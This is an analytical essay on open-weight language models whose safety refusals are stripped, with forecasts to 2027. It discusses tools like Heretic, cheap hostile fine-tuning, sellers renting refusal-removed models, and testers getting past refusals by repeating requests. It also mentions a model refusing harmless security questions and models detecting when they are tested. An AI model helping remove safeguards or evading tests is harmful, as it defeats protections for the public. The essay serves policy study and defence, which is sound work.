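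Demand from role-players explains the early work on removing refusals better than it explains the altered models being made now. Erotic role-play and storytelling make up only 5.6% of the public applications that 10a Labs found, and people who use SillyTavern through OpenRouter mostly choose ordinary models. If developers released models that didn't refuse fiction, role-players would have less reason to alter them, but security testers and people who simply dislike refusals would carry on. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained in June 2026 when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

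A fourth difficulty is size. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that 41% of the entries in its data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or a gaming card. Leading open models are now far larger. Sources disagree about GLM-5.3: *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives it 320 billion parameters, while SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says it has the same design as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the two figures give

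320 billion × 0.5 bytes = 160 GB, and 753 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 377 GB.

The weights alone would fill seven 24 GB gaming cards in the first case and 16 cards in the second. A model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, would fill 63.

Rented computers narrow this gap. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Those prices are for the ordinary hosted models, but Abliteration offers GLM-5.3 without its refusals for $20 a month.

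When people rely on a seller to run a model, some of the control lost through home use returns. The seller can close accounts and must obey the law where it operates, and police can request its payment records. The most capable models with their refusals removed may therefore be easier to supervise than the small ones on people's laptops, unless users rent machines and run the models themselves.

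### The case that refusals won't last

The main argument for expecting refusals to be short-lived is an asymmetry. A developer publishes a fixed set of weights and has to protect it against everybody, while the people attacking it can keep trying with better tools and need only one success that they can share. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of removing a model's refusals, the chance that at least one would succeed is

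1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

10a Labs counted more than 1,000 producers, but more than half of their recent models were made with one tool, Heretic, so they represent far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. A defence that stopped Heretic would stop many of them at once, but one update to Heretic would also get all of them past the defence. The speed with which GLM-5.3 lost its refusals fits this argument, as does Young's finding that newer models are not generally more resistant.

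An altered copy will very likely exist, as predicted, but the prediction is less informative about how many people will use it. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and consider highly motivated criminals the main concern. Refusals can still stop someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse and doesn't plan to look for another model. The numbers of downloads and altered models don't show how often this happens.

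Removing a model's refusals can also change less than forecasters might expect. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions from its compiled code. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. A version with its refusals removed would have saved them some trouble but given them little they couldn't already get.

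If refusals last only days, governments and companies need protection that works after the model has answered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for more resilience to their risks. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and having plans to respond to cyberattacks. They also warn that little concrete evidence shows how well most such measures work against AI-assisted threats. The argument about refusals therefore supports investing in resilience, though resilience may not be enough.

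### Whether an open model adds to the danger

Another view is that it hardly matters whether refusals survive if the model adds no danger. Bengio and colleagues define a release's marginal risk as how much it increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere.

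The history supports this argument. People have been publishing language models without refusals since at least 2023, yet *Beyond the Binary* reported in February 2026 that open-weight models had not led to widespread catastrophic misuse. The paper warns against mistaking this for evidence of safety. That warning seems too strong, because those models had plenty of time to contribute to a catastrophe. Their record is some evidence about models of similar ability, though very little about models that can break into a browser.

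The fairest way to judge what a new open model adds is to compare it with the best model an attacker could already download and alter. For GLM-5.3, this may have been GLM-5.2. A developer might instead argue that GLM-5.3 adds little because closed models can do the same things, but attackers could not freely use Claude Mythos Preview, and other closed models have filters. When the task was to take control of open-source programs, the gap between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 was small in absolute terms, but GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded and GLM-5.2 never did.

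A comparison at release can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards, and which further fine-tuning could make less safe. They also note that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so the original result may be wrong. They propose deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For an open model, the new evaluation may come too late to withdraw anything, but it could still warn defenders.

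A little arithmetic shows how quickly small increases add up. If each developer allows itself to be 10% more dangerous than the best existing open model, then after eight such releases the danger has grown by a factor of

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1,

although no single release looked alarming. "Danger" has no agreed unit, so the calculation is only an illustration of a problem that Bengio and colleagues also describe. A fixed limit on acceptable danger would avoid it, but the limit might then stop a developer from releasing something that an attacker could get elsewhere.

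The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent and that none of the signatories sells access to a leading closed model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the letter that open models spread economic benefits and strengthen competition, and said his company had never asked for a ban on them. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing a defence would take years.

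Each side has money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. These interests are a good reason to distrust both sides' confidence, but they aren't evidence of who is right. The balance probably differs by subject. Software makers can repair a flaw within days of learning of it, though many users are slow to install the repair, and nothing comparable exists for a new biological virus.

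Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to find out whether open ones add risk. That is the right way to settle the question, but developers seldom do it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards it proposes, and most met none. Marginal risk is a sensible standard, but the people who use it to defend a particular release usually lack the measurements it requires.

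### Deeper safeguards and control over distribution

Developers might still break the pattern by making models that are less dangerous without their refusals. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company did this by cutting hacking data. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

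This is a more interesting test than another round of refusal training, because filtering out hacking should also make a model worse at programming. Yet Moonshot says the new model rivals the best American ones at programming. If independent testers confirm both claims, it will be good evidence that developers can separate the two skills better than their overlap suggests. The testers would also have to train the model on hacking material to see how quickly it regained the ability to hack, because an attacker could do the same.

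Casper estimates that curating the training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering, while other techniques resist a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at best. Ten times that, or about 2,000 steps, would take about three and a half hours on two processors at the speed of the EleutherAI team's experiments on a small model. The team's own filtered models lasted much longer, but on a subject where good text is scarce, whereas material about hacking is plentiful online.

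Controlling distribution also has some merit, because a hosting company could act against the few accounts that make most of the copies instead of pursuing more than 1,000 producers. This would mainly inconvenience people who rely on ready-made files, at least until other accounts took over. The accounts also repackage ordinary models, so closing them would affect many users who have no interest in removing refusals.

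Governments have much more power over a hosted model than over an open one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. No order could disable a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

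The decision to publish is the surest point of control over an open model. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives partners time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Two weeks was short compared with the four or five months by which GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could delay longer, or widen access in stages and stop if the tests went badly, but it would risk losing users to a competitor that published sooner.

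Withholding weights doesn't always keep them private, as the LLaMA leak showed. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen closed model would have more dangerous abilities than the open models of its time, and the thief could remove its refusals too.

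### Rules that leave open models out

American policy in the summer of 2026 focused on closed models. An executive order in June required a framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework officials showed to companies on 4 August was voluntary and covered only closed-source models. Fortune (2026) notes that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, which are the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering whether to include open models.

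A practical reason for the omission is that the United States can ask its own companies to submit a model but has little power over a Chinese developer that publishes one. At the time, officials were also considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei objected that criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses, so a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He thinks safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

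Rules could have more effect on companies that sell refusal-removed models. These companies are easy to identify and have something to lose, and customers who want the largest models tend to turn to them. A law that held sellers responsible for foreseeable misuse would not apply to a person with a downloaded copy, but it could make the most capable altered models harder to use. The law would first have to settle who is responsible when one person trains a model, another alters it and a third rents it out, which Bengio and colleagues describe as unclear.

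### Six conditional forecasts to the end of 2027

The percentages below are rough judgements, not the output of a calculation. Each forecast applies only if its condition holds.

1. **How long refusals last.** If a leading developer publishes weights and relies mainly on trained refusals, someone will publish a version that answers most of the requests the original declined within 30 days (95%). One widely used model that kept most of its refusals through six months of public attempts would count against this. Two would suggest that the pattern had broken.

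2. **Whether missing knowledge returns.** If a developer keeps a dangerous subject out of pretraining and good text on it is hard to obtain, removing the model's refusals will not restore the missing ability, and nobody will publicly demonstrate a cheap way to restore it within a year of release (75%). A tester who brought such a model up to the level of an unfiltered one for under $10,000, using only public text, would show that the forecast was wrong. Hacking is a harder subject to keep out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more likely than not to regain most of its missing skill in such a test (60%). If it did not, developers would have a stronger case for filtering than the evidence now supports.

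3. **Who removes them.** As long as removing refusals takes little skill, role-players will account for a minority of the demand. A repeat of the 10a Labs count would classify less than 10% of public applications as erotic role-play or storytelling (85%). A share above 20% would count against the forecast. So would a good survey in which most producers said that they altered models mainly for fiction.

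4. **Where people run the largest ones.** If the best open models still have hundreds of billions of parameters, most use of their refusal-removed versions will be on rented computers or through companies that sell access (80%). Evidence against this would include home users running compressed copies in large numbers, or affordable home machines with several hundred gigabytes of suitable memory. In either case, rules for sellers would matter less.

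5. **How far copies spread.** If a hosting site deletes an altered model that other people have already repackaged at least ten times, a person who looks for it a month later will still find a working copy (90%). Deletion will work much better for the many models that nobody has copied. The forecast would fail if several hosting sites removed such models together and testers then could not find half of them.

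6. **How soon dangerous abilities follow.** If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, a refusal-removed open model will match the hacking ability of today's best closed models by the end of 2027 (80%), and removing the refusals will account for less than a tenth of the delay. A gap of more than a year in tests by AISI or its American counterpart would count against this. Harm is less certain, but a government or major security firm will probably attribute a serious attack to such a model by then (60%). If none does, that would be modest evidence that the added risk is smaller than the tests suggest, because attackers can hide which model they used.
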